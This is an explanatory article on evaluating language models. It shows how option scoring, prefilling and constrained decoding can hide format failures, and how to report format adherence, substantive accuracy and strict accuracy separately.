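Developers often shrink a model to make it cheaper to run. One way is pruning, which removes some of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers then check that the smaller model's benchmark scores haven't dropped. If they use option scoring, this check can miss damage to the model's writing.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested Qwen3-8B before and after removing half of its weights with a method called WANDA. They used 200 questions about short passages in each of nine languages, and asked each question in three ways:

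| Format | What the model does | Average relative loss after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | writes an answer without seeing any options | 0.21 |
| Written answer with options | sees four options and writes an answer | 0.10 |
| Option scoring | gives a probability to each of the four answers | 0.05 |

The last column divides the fall in accuracy by how far accuracy could have fallen in that format. Option-scored accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, a small drop that would reassure most developers. But of the questions the original model got right in both formats, the pruned model got 28.1% wrong as open questions while still getting them right under option scoring. The share was 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The overall share was higher for two other pruned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct (38.7%) and Phi-3-mini (49.6%).

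So option scoring made the pruned models look better, but format explains little of the difference. Wen and colleagues accepted any reply that contained the reference answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so models weren't penalized for a preamble or an extra sentence. Most of the difference comes from the list of options, which includes the right answer. The gap between open questions and option scoring is 0.16, and 0.11 of it disappears when the model writes its answer with the options in view. The remaining 0.05 is the fairer comparison, because the model sees the same options under both methods.

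Some of the failures may still concern the style of the answer. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427", which matched the reference. The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which is compatible with the reference but less precise, and got no credit. Adding one solved example to the prompt reduced the loss from pruning from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example may have helped by showing what kind of answer the question required.

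The right answers also still ranked high in the pruned model's probability distribution. On questions the model got wrong in writing but right under option scoring, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5. In a smaller test, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one right answer in ten random samples barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. In smaller Qwen3 models, however, pruning reduced option-scored accuracy at least as much as open-answer accuracy, so the damage did show up in option scoring.

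Pruning can hurt long replies in particular because the model builds on its own mistakes. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) explains that a deviation at one generation step carries over into later ones and can make the text collapse within a few steps. Scoring answer letters uses only one step, so these errors can't accumulate.

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found a similar contrast after removing layers, the successive processing stages of a model, from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. On MMLU, removing a middle or later layer substantially lowered accuracy when the models wrote their answers, but not when the answer options were scored. The paper attributes the drop to multi-step reasoning, which it says needs many layers. However, garbled text or an unreadable final answer could also lower a written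 score, so the drop doesn't establish the cause.

Evaluators can check for garbled text separately. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) does this using the replies that EleutherAI's harness saves during an ordinary run. It flags a reply if a file-compression program can shrink it to less than 30% of its size, or if one three-word sequence makes up more than half of it. When half the weights were removed, the check flagged 50–70% of replies on IFEval, a test of instruction following. A low score there would mostly reflect a loss of fluency, so calling it a formatting problem would be misleading.

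Fluency and accuracy don't always decline together. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing one layer from a Mistral model made it ramble after giving a valid answer, with no matching drop in task performance. That would be a format failure wherever the reply must contain only the answer. In Qwen and Llama models, the text stayed largely intact near the points where accuracy on mathematics and programming dropped sharply.

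Multiple-choice scores can also hide damage from unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to make weapons. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared several methods on the abilities a model is supposed to keep. One method, NPO, preserved multiple-choice accuracy about as well as a competing group of methods but did substantially worse on open questions. Multiple-choice accuracy therefore overstated how well NPO preserved those abilities. A low multiple-choice score on the forbidden subject is also ambiguous, since the model may have lost the knowledge, changed how it ranks the options, or stopped writing coherent text.

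### A results table that mixes the methods

Some published tables put log-likelihood option scores and scores for written answers in the same column. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, for example, tests models on 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions with three options each. It scores the five open-weight models by the length-adjusted log-likelihood of each option. The three closed models had to reply with only 0, 1 or 2 inside an answer tag, and any invalid reply counted as wrong.

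| Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | written | 90.9 |
| GPT-5 | written | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | option scoring | 89.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | option scoring | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | written | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | option scoring | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | option scoring | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | option scoring | 70.4 |

Models within each group can reasonably be compared because they were scored by the same method. Qwen3-Coder beat Llama 3.1 8B by 19 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Gemini 3 Flash by 4.4 points. The table can also show that a closed model answered at least 90% of the questions correctly in the required format.

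The table can't show whether Qwen3-Coder knows more mathematics than Gemini 3 Flash, although it scored 2.9 points higher. Of the two, only Gemini could lose points for a badly formed reply, and the table doesn't separate invalid replies from wrong answers. A closed model may also have reasoned before writing its tag, while the option scores were computed directly from the prompt. These differences could favor either model, and the other studies found gaps between scoring methods much larger than 2.9 points.

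The same uncertainty affects the paper's conclusion that the best open-weight model approaches the closed ones. Qwen3-Coder was 1.5 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 1,500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about one point if the two scores are treated as independent, so the gap would be hard to interpret even if both models had been scored the same way. The comparison would be fair if the open-weight models also had to write tagged answers.

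### Disagreement without a format failure

When the two methods disagree, the model may have chosen a different answer in writing. Lyu and colleagues give an example from TruthfulQA, "Can you teach an old dog new tricks?" The model's highest-scoring letter was A, which says that you can. In writing, the model replied that the correct answer was "(B) You can't teach an old dog new tricks" and explained why. The reply states its choice clearly enough for a reasonable extraction rule to find it. Option scoring marked the model correct even though its written answer was wrong.

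For the same reason, the 51.4% mismatch for Llama 2 7B in *My Answer is C* is not a rate of format failure. The classifier accepted any wording, so a mismatch meant that the model had chosen another option or refused. A reply can also break the format without causing a mismatch. For the H2O question, if B has the highest letter score and the prompt asks for a single letter, there are four possibilities:

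| | Required format | Another format |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice as option scoring | B | Sure! The answer is B. |
| Different choice | A | Sure! The answer is A. |

The bottom row contains the mismatches, and the right-hand column contains the format failures. RedSage-Qwen3 probably belongs mostly in the top right, since it usually wrote the right letter and then added more text. Qwen3.6 must often have been in the bottom left. On RedSage-Bench, 86.6% of its replies matched the right answer exactly, so at most 13.4% had the wrong format. But its option score was only 59.2%, so on at least 27.4% of the questions it wrote the right answer in the right format even though option scoring picked a wrong one.

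## Forcing the format with prefixes and constrained decoding

A developer who needs a parseable answer can use software to write the start of the answer for the model or to block every token that would break the format. If an evaluator does the same during a test, the score no longer shows how often the model would get the format wrong by itself.

### Writing the start of the answer

In EleutherAI's harness, an evaluator can set the `gen_prefix` field to text such as "The answer is: ". With a chat template, the harness formats the question as the user's turn, then adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by the prefix. The model continues from the prefix as if it had written it. Without a chat template, the harness puts the prefix at the end of the prompt.

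The same technique is called prefilling when a developer uses it through a chat service. In Anthropic's interface, the developer ends the request with an unfinished assistant message, and the model continues it. Models that don't support this return an error.

For the H2O question, the prefix makes "Sure" an unlikely next token and a letter a likely one, but it doesn't rule anything out. The model could still continue with "water", or write "B" and then three paragraphs. EleutherAI's list of settings describes gen_prefix as a "constrained-decoding prefix", which is misleading because the field only adds text.

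A prefix can also change option scores. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities of the option letters with and without a prefix ending in "my answer is:". The paper tested eight instruction-tuned models on 14 benchmarks, and also tried an extra prompt instruction instead of the prefix. The table shows five of the models.

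| Model | MMLU, plain prompt | MMLU, extra instruction | MMLU, prefix | Average gain from prefix, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9 | 70.2 | 72.1 | +25.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 45.9 | 48.1 | 52.4 | +14.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 76.4 | 78.8 | 79.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 63.7 | 68.4 | +6.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 62.1 | 57.0 | 63.9 | +1.8 |

The prefix must have produced these gains by changing how the models ranked the letters. Making "Sure" less likely couldn't have produced them, since option scoring ignores that token. One likely reason the ranking changed is that "A" is also an English word. A reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" adds to the probability of the token "A", even though it chooses C. After "my answer is:", the letter is much more likely to be a choice. Gemma-2-9B's score without the prefix therefore badly understated its ability. Prefixes don't always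 help, though. With one, Gemma-7B's accuracy on a test of moral decisions fell from 77.5% to 64.3%.

### Blocking tokens that break the format

Constrained decoding does rule tokens out. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe it as a loop that runs once for each token of the reply:

1. The software checks what the reply contains so far and works out which tokens the format allows next.
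2. The model computes its next-token probabilities as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the reply, or stops if the token is the end marker.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula for the third step. If $V_t$ is the set of tokens that the format allows at position $t$, the new probability of an allowed token $s$ is

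$$P_{\text{forced}}(s) = \frac{P(s)}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s' \in V_t} P(s')$$

Suppose the format for the H2O question allows only a single capital letter from A to D. In the invented example from the start, these letters have a total probability of 0.23, so $Z_1 = 0.23$:

| Next token | Model's probability | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.55 | 0 |
| The | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.65 |
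| A | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| all other tokens together | 0.02 | 0 |

Greedy decoding now writes "B" instead of "Sure". At the next position the format allows only the end marker, so the reply stops there.

### The same choice as option scoring

If each label is a single token, $Z_1$ is the option mass, which doesn't affect the ranking of the letters. On the same prompt, greedy constrained decoding therefore outputs the letter that option scoring chooses, and the two accuracies are identical.

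Constrained decoding therefore hides the same failure as option scoring. Of the two hypothetical models, the one with an option mass of 0.09 would have opened with "Sure", but under the constraint it writes "C" and stops, just like the one with 0.90. Any model would reach 100% format adherence this way, even one that never writes a letter without the constraint.

As with unforced greedy decoding, greedy constrained decoding can choose a different answer from option scoring when the options have several tokens. Suppose the options are New York, New Delhi and Paris. The model gives "New" a probability of 0.5 and "Paris" 0.4, and after "New" it gives "York" 0.5 and "Delhi" 0.4. Option scoring chooses Paris, which has a probability of 0.4, compared with 0.25 for New York and 0.20 for New Delhi. Greedy constrained decoding starts with "New", which is more probable than "Paris" because two options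 share it, and then picks "York".

Borchmann's paper on ARC Challenge calls option scoring "effectively a variant of constrained decoding" for most multiple-choice problems. Besides the usual reasons for option scoring, such as its use on base models, Borchmann sees an advantage in preventing the model from reasoning at length before it answers.

Borchmann also argues that listing the options in the prompt makes option scores comparable with written ones, so researchers can compare open models with models whose companies don't expose probabilities. Listing the options helps because a model that can't see them has little reason to write one word for word, whereas with a lettered list both methods score the same letter. But the two scores can still differ, as Llama 2 13B's did by 7.4 points in *My Answer is C*, where the prompts listed the options. The scores are certain to match only if the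 evaluator also forces the written answer to be a letter, and then the written test adds no new information.

### When the forced score is the relevant one

Format failures that occur without forcing may not matter if the product also enforces the format. Suppose a company uses a model to sort emails into four categories, and its software allows only the four labels. The company doesn't need to know whether the model would otherwise have begun with "Sure!". The forced score is the relevant one, and option scoring takes little compute to produce it.

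This argument is good where it applies, and enforcement is now a standard feature. Anthropic's developer guide *Structured outputs* describes a system in which the developer sends a JSON schema, a machine-readable description of the required fields and their types. The service turns the schema into a grammar and blocks tokens that would violate it. Such a system should prevent the code fences that made all of GPT-4o's JSON replies unreadable in the study by Galeone and colleagues.

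However, the test has to run the model the same way the product does. Anthropic's grammar doesn't apply to the reasoning a model does before its answer, and the service adds its own format instructions to the prompt. An option score computed directly from the benchmark prompt includes neither the reasoning nor the added instructions.

Existing systems also can't enforce every format. Anthropic's system doesn't support limits on the length of a text field, and violations of such limits caused most of the failures that remained in Verma's study after the fences were gone. Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding systems on about 10,000 real-world schemas and found that the best supported twice as many as the worst.

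### What enforcement does not guarantee

Anthropic lists three ways a reply can be invalid even with a supported schema. A refusal takes precedence over the schema, the token limit can cut a reply off, and a value from a fixed list can come back with different capitalization, such as "Conversation Topic 3" for "Conversation topic 3". A strict comparison with the answer key would mark that last reply wrong.

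Wrong values in a valid reply are a bigger problem. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and checked every value in the resulting JSON. GPT-5.4's replies fit the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and 46.9% of its replies were fully correct. The best model for each type of source got 83.0% of values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

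These figures somewhat understate what the models knew because the marking was strict. For example, "United States" got no credit when the answer key had "American". But some errors were real. One model described someone as an "American country music artist" when the source mentioned only a country music artist. A schema check can't catch this kind of error because both descriptions are valid strings.

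*The Format Tax* contains a more extreme case. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, solve competition mathematics problems with enforced XML, and its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." A parser would accept this reply, although it contains no answer. When they requested the format without enforcing it, the model lost less than three points on average. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) raises a similar concern, "wrong answer, valid schema", about models with fewer than three billion parameters.

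### The dispute over reasoning

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether requiring a format makes models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) reported large drops in accuracy on reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% in free text and 48.9% when the prompt specified JSON with particular fields. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4%. On classification tasks, which need less reasoning, JSON often matched or beat free text.

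Some of the loss had causes other than weaker reasoning. Tam and colleagues report parsing errors in 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies on GSM8K, which probably explains much of its drop. They also found that when GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to join the last letters of four names in JSON mode, it always put the answer before the reasoning, so it had to answer without working anything out first.

In *Say What You Mean*, a reply on behalf of .txt, which develops constrained-decoding software, Kurt objected that the prompts for free text and JSON were too different to compare. One JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With a better prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 73% on the last-letter task when it wrote JSON without enforcement and 77% with it. The difference is only six questions out of 150, which is weak evidence that enforcement helps, but it is some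 evidence against a large loss from enforcement.

Kurt also scored one set of Tam and colleagues' saved free-text replies with three different parsers. The score was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with Tam and colleagues' own language-model parser, and 61% with a looser set of patterns. The choice of parser therefore changed the score far more than enforcing the format did in Kurt's own test.

Later studies separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Geng and colleagues found that enforcement improved accuracy by up to 4%, even on GSM8K. Lee and colleagues measured the two effects separately in their six open-weight models. Of the 39 combinations of model, benchmark and format with a statistically significant loss in accuracy, 36 already showed the loss when the prompt only asked for the format. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt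 asked for the format, and 55.7% when the format was also enforced.

Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% in the same experiments. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in invalid replies, so their accuracy figures don't reflect this improvement. If validity and correctness were unrelated, the share of replies that were both correct and valid would have risen from about 32% to 51%. A developer whose program rejects invalid replies would gain much more from enforcement than the accuracy figures suggest.

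Castillo's *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* also found that the prompt matters. On a task that required tracking shuffled objects, Gemini scored 97.2% in free text but 86.2% when the software enforced a schema that the prompt didn't mention. Across both ways of supplying the schema, in the prompt or only in the settings, structured output did about as well as free text.

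Nguyen and colleagues went further in October 2026 and proved that enforcement can't hurt under certain conditions. They hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and assume that the format allows the right answer $Y^*$. The constraint then divides the probability of each of the answer's $T$ tokens by the matching $Z_t$:

$$P_{\text{forced}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(Y^*)$$

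Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so dividing by it can't lower the probability. But in the proof, a right answer in any other format counts as wrong. For the H2O question, the constraint raises the probability of a bare "B" from 0.15 to 0.65. If the unconstrained model nearly always goes on to answer "water" after starting with "Sure!" or "The", a person reading its replies might mark 95% of them right. Enforcement would then raise strict accuracy but lower substantive accuracy. The proof is therefore compatible with the small average loss that Lee and colleagues measured.

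It also doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself. Nguyen and colleagues compared two setups on the last-letter task. In one, the model had to put both its reasoning and its answer into enforced JSON. In the other, it reasoned freely and a second model, Qwen3-32B, converted the result to JSON, with or without enforcement.

| Model | Reasoning inside enforced JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON | Free reasoning, then enforced JSON |
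|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 60.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.1 | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6 | 87.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.0 | 89.6 | 91.6 |

Enforcing the format of the final answer raised all six scores by one to three points. Some of the gain comes from a rule that the answer must have exactly four letters, which provides information about the answer as well as its format. Five of the six models did worse when they had to reason inside the JSON, although those scores varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

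Lee and colleagues also found that answering first and formatting afterward significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. This approach requires a second call to a model. A method from an earlier paper by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) avoids the second call by letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, then switching to constrained output. In the October experiments, the trigger was usually the model's own end marker, and the switch added fewer than 15 tokens.

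The effect of enforcement can still differ sharply between models. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), it raised one model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but lowered the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a much larger model, from 92.5% to 35.0%. Developers who plan to enforce a format should therefore measure accuracy with enforcement on.

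## How to measure format adherence alongside accuracy

An accuracy score for written answers doesn't show whether a model lost points for wrong answers or for the wrong format. To separate the two, an evaluator can check every reply once for format and once for substance, then count the four possible results:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Required format | $a$ | $b$ |
| Another format | $c$ | $d$ |

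For the H2O question, a bare "B" belongs in $a$ and "Sure! The substance is salt" belongs in $d$. A reply that gives no answer counts as wrong, so it usually falls in $d$ too.

With $N$ questions in total, the counts give four rates:

$$\text{format adherence} = \frac{a+b}{N} \qquad \text{substantive accuracy} = \frac{a+c}{N}$$

$$\text{strict accuracy} = \frac{a}{N} \qquad \text{accuracy among well-formatted responses} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

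Strict accuracy is format adherence multiplied by accuracy among well-formatted responses:

$$\frac{a}{N} = \frac{a+b}{N} \times \frac{a}{a+b}$$

A strict score can therefore rise because more replies follow the format, because those replies are right more often, or for both reasons. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, use the same equation for answer extraction, where the first factor is the share of replies from which the extractor gets an answer. They point out that the equation only describes a score and doesn't explain what caused a change.

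Strict accuracy, the share of replies that are both right and correctly formatted, can't be calculated from substantive accuracy and format adherence alone. If 80% of a model's answers are right and 70% of its replies follow the format, strict accuracy could be anything from 50% to 70%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The evaluator has to check both properties on each reply and record how many replies have both, only the right answer, only the right format, or neither.

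### Two models, two rankings

Here are the results of two invented models on the same 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, required format | 560 | 680 |
| Wrong, required format | 140 | 300 |
| Right, another format | 240 | 10 |
| Wrong, another format | 60 | 10 |
| Substantive accuracy | 80% | 69% |
| Format adherence | 70% | 98% |
| Strict accuracy | 56% | 68% |
| Accuracy among well-formatted responses | 80% | 69.4% |

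Model A answers more questions correctly, but Model B gives more correct answers in the required format. Option scoring would rank A first if it picked the same answers the models give in writing. A developer who chose A on that basis for a program that rejects badly formatted replies would get 120 fewer usable correct answers than with B.

B has higher strict accuracy, but A could be the better choice if the developer can repair enough of the wrongly formatted replies. If a repair step recovers a share $r$ of the right answers in the wrong format, A gives $560 + 240r$ right answers and B gives $680 + 10r$, so A gives more once $r$ exceeds about 52%.

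Wrong answers in the right format also matter because the program accepts them, whereas it can retry or alert someone when it rejects a badly formatted reply. B gives 300 of these wrong answers and A gives 140. Suppose each accepted right answer scores one point, each accepted wrong answer loses $w$ points, and each rejected reply scores zero. A then scores $560 - 140w$ and B scores $680 - 300w$, so A is better if $w$ is above 0.75.

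### Why accuracy among well-formatted responses can mislead

Some scripts exclude replies they cannot parse from the average, so they report accuracy only on well-formatted responses. This is a problem because the model's formatting then determines which questions count toward the score.

A hypothetical Model C answers easy questions with a single letter and rambles on hard ones. It follows the format on 100 of the 1,000 questions and gets 95 of those right. Of the other 900, it gets 300 right. Its accuracy among well-formatted responses is 95%, above A's 80%, but its substantive accuracy is 39.5% and its strict accuracy is 9.5%. One cybersecurity script produced an extreme case of this when it gave Gemma-4 a score of 100% based on two readable replies out of 1,000.

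The rate can even fall while a model improves. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. To earn the reward, the model had to give the right answer inside a tag or a box. They reported strict accuracy, lenient accuracy (which ignores the format) and the share of replies with a valid tag or box. The last row below follows from their figures:

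| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Format adherence | 9.2% | 53.3% |
| Lenient accuracy | 27.5% | 30.8% |
| Strict accuracy | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| Accuracy among well-formatted responses | 54% | 33% |

The last row probably looks worse after training because the untrained model used the required format mostly on problems it found easy, while the trained model used it on harder ones too. Read alone, that row would suggest that training had badly damaged the model. The published rates and margins of error imply a test of about 120 problems, so the 54% comes from only 6 right answers among 11 replies.

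These figures also show that estimating strict accuracy from averages is risky. Du and colleagues found that lenient accuracy multiplied by adherence came within 2.5 percentage points of strict accuracy in every condition they checked. But for the untrained model, the product is 2.5%, half the actual strict accuracy.

Accuracy among well-formatted responses is still useful alongside the adherence rate, because users can judge from it how far to trust an answer the program has accepted. About 31% of Model B's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 20% of Model A's.

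### A testing procedure

An evaluator can get all of these numbers from one set of runs:

1. Fix the required format, and write the program that checks it, before running any model.
2. Run option scoring and generation on the same questions, and save the full text of every written reply.
3. Mark the saved replies with a strict extractor, which accepts only the required format, and a lenient one, which accepts a clearly stated answer in any form.
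4. Have people read a sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote them.
5. Report the four counts and the option score, with paired confidence intervals for any differences, and list refusals and truncated replies separately.

The first step matters because the choice of format can favor some models. *R³L* (2026), a paper on a training method, tested four models on mathematics with two answer formats and is one of the few papers to publish both sets of scores. On GSM8K, two Qwen2.5 models scored about 7 points lower when they had to use answer tags instead of the LaTeX box used in their training. Most of the other differences were within 2 points. An evaluator who tried both formats and then picked one could move Qwen2.5 up or down a ranking.

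The checker also needs an exact definition of success. Chang and colleagues count a reply as following the format if it contains the required answer marker and some content anywhere, even if it also contains an answer in another format. That definition suits their study of what models learn in training, but a program that accepts only a bare letter needs a checker that tests the whole reply.

Generation takes the most compute in this procedure. An evaluator who has only enough compute for option scoring can use the exact_match_mc metric and the option mass as early warnings of format problems.

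The lenient extractor has to work equally well on every model in the comparison. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) used 500 MMLU questions to compare a mathematics model before and after reinforcement learning. A loose extractor found an answer in 80.4% of replies before training and 99.8% after, and the measured gain was 14.2 points. A more careful extractor found answers in 93.4% and 96.0% of the same replies, and the gain shrank to 3.8 points. Lyu therefore recommends naming the extractor behind every score and reporting how often it finds an answer in the untrained model's replies. Replies without a readable answer should count as wrong, since excluding them can raise the score if they are mostly replies to hard questions.

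Reading a sample by hand shows whether the extractor's errors affect a comparison. Chang and colleagues define an extractor's net bias as the share of replies it wrongly credits minus the share it wrongly rejects. The error in the measured gap between two models equals the difference in the extractor's net bias on them, so equal biases cancel out. The readers should therefore check replies from each model, including some that the two extractors marked differently. Even if readers find no errors in 100 randomly chosen replies, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

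Confidence intervals should be paired because the models answer the same questions. In a paired bootstrap, the software draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' results for each question together. It recalculates the difference between the models, repeats the process a few thousand times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of those differences.

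Suppose Models A and B both gave correct, well-formatted answers to 450 questions. Then only A did so on 110 questions and only B on 230. B's 12-point lead has a 95% interval of about 8.5 to 15.5 points, compared with 7.8 to 16.2 if the evaluator ignores the pairing. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides paired intervals and McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which exactly one model succeeds. The same methods can compare one model's option score with its generated score.

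Such intervals account only for the choice of questions. They don't measure how much a result would change if a developer retrained the model. The training results below show that this change can matter a great deal.

Refusals and truncated replies should each be counted separately because they have different remedies. A higher token limit may fix a truncated reply, while a refusal may be deliberate. Lyu had to leave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model out of the main results because nearly all its replies hit the 2,048-token limit, and counting those replies as format failures would have been misleading.

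### Which number to use

To find out what a model knows, an evaluator should look at substantive accuracy and use the option score as a second measurement. If the two are close, the result probably doesn't depend much on the method. If the option score is much higher, the model may be failing to state the answers it ranks first, or it may be choosing different answers when it writes a reply. The evaluator can read the saved replies to see which. A much lower option score often means that the model benefits from reasoning before it answers.

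For deployment decisions, the main number is strict accuracy, measured with the product's own parser and any format enforcement or retries the product uses. The developer also needs the number of wrong answers that the parser accepts.

Deciding whether a new prompt or more training has helped requires the change in substantive accuracy and the change in adherence. If a lenient extractor stands in for a full reading of each reply, a gain in strict accuracy splits into two parts:

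$$\Delta_{\text{strict}} = \Delta_{\text{lenient}} + (\text{gap before} - \text{gap after})$$

The gap is lenient accuracy minus strict accuracy, which is roughly the share of replies whose right answer the strict extractor can't parse. Chang and colleagues use this equation to separate out the part of a training gain that comes from making right answers parseable.

### A better prompt that mostly improved the format

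*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much this split can change a conclusion. The paper tested methods in which a model studies its attempts at practice problems and writes advice for itself. This advice is added to the prompt, and the model's weights don't change. With one method, TF-GRPO, a small version of Gemma 4 improved by 6.1 points on 200 competition mathematics problems, averaged over five runs.

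The prompt asked for the final answer in a LaTeX box, and Gemma often left the box out. Zhang and colleagues then had another model, Qwen3.8-27B, extract the final answers from the replies that the usual marking had failed. The gain fell to 1.5 points. (The 91.1 in the table follows from the published final score and gain.)

| Marking | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual marking | 67.7 | 73.8 | +6.1 |
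| With a model extracting the answers | 91.1 | 92.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap | 23.4 | 18.8 | −4.6 |

About three quarters of the original gain came from making right answers readable. The remaining 1.5 points equal three problems out of 200. Even after the improvement, the usual marking underrated Gemma by about 19 points, a much larger error than the gain under study.

The second marking may be somewhat generous, because the extraction model read only failed replies and so could add credit but not remove it. It still supports the conclusion that the advice taught Gemma little mathematics. But the 6.1 points are a real improvement for someone whose program reads only the box.

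The same study found a similar effect in Ministral 3 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. Scoring required an exact match, so Ministral lost points when it surrounded right answers with extra detail. The optimized advice was to be brief. Zhang and colleagues also added a fixed instruction to the prompts from both before and after optimization: "Answer only what the question asks. Avoid extraneous details." The gains from three methods then fell from 2.8, 1.1 and 3.1 points to −0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. A short handwritten instruction may therefore provide most of the benefit of optimization here, although gains didn't fall consistently across the other models and tasks.

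The study searched for the reference answer in replies that exact matching had rejected, to count those that were right. It left out some refusals, because a model can say it is unable to determine the answer and still repeat text that contains the answer.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The program checks for the answer in a particular place, so a correct answer anywhere else gets no reward. The model can therefore increase its reward by solving more problems or by putting more of its answers in the right place.

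Rewarding format alone can raise a model's score considerably. Lyu cites an experiment that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for writing anything in a LaTeX box, right or wrong. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding right answers.

Chang and colleagues trained four small models on GSM8K problems and required the final answer to follow four hash marks. Their strict extractor takes the first answer after the marks. The lenient one does the same but falls back on the last number in the reply if it finds no such answer. The last two columns split each strict gain, in percentage points:

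| Model | Strict, before | Strict, after | Gain in lenient accuracy | Gain from a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | +4.6 | +59.7 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | +5.2 | +26.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | −0.2 | +14.1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | +4.1 | +15.8 |

The smallest Qwen model's strict accuracy rose by 64 points, but its lenient accuracy rose by fewer than 5. Its low starting score also depended heavily on the prompt. With a reworded prompt, the untrained model scored 54.4%, a gain about two thirds as large as the one from training.

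The last number in a reply isn't always the model's answer, so lenient accuracy is only an estimate. In three settings, people read samples of the replies to identify the model's actual answer. In each setting, the model's real improvement was smaller than its gain under the strict extractor.

Training a model to use one format can also make it worse at following another. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to put its answers in a box, then asked for the hash marks instead. Before training, 95.5% of its replies followed that request. The rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five training runs and rose by 2.5 in the fifth. Nearly all the failing replies in those four runs had the answer in a box. Testing only the trained format would not have revealed this damage, nor would testing only the fifth run.

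Lyu examined whether training on mathematics improves a model's answers in other subjects, as some developers have reported. The study compared four pairs of released models of about seven billion parameters, each pair with one version from before reinforcement learning and one from after. Lyu scored them on MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder variant) and ARC Challenge, using extractors copied from public code. In the comparisons with a clear gain, the average was 22.5 points. When Lyu rescored the same replies with one extractor that accepted both boxed and unboxed answers, the average gain fell to 4.0 points, which means 82% of the original gain came from format.

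Before training, the models usually stated their answers in a sentence, but after training they more often used the box, where most of the public extractors searched first. Lyu also had language models read a sample of replies without showing them the answer key or which model had written each reply. Their readings put the share at 77%, but no person checked the replies.

The choice of extractor could even decide whether training seemed to help. These are the results for one pair on 500 ARC Challenge questions:

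| Extractor | Gain from training |
|---|---|
| Reads only the box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's extractor (box or stated answer) | +9.8 |
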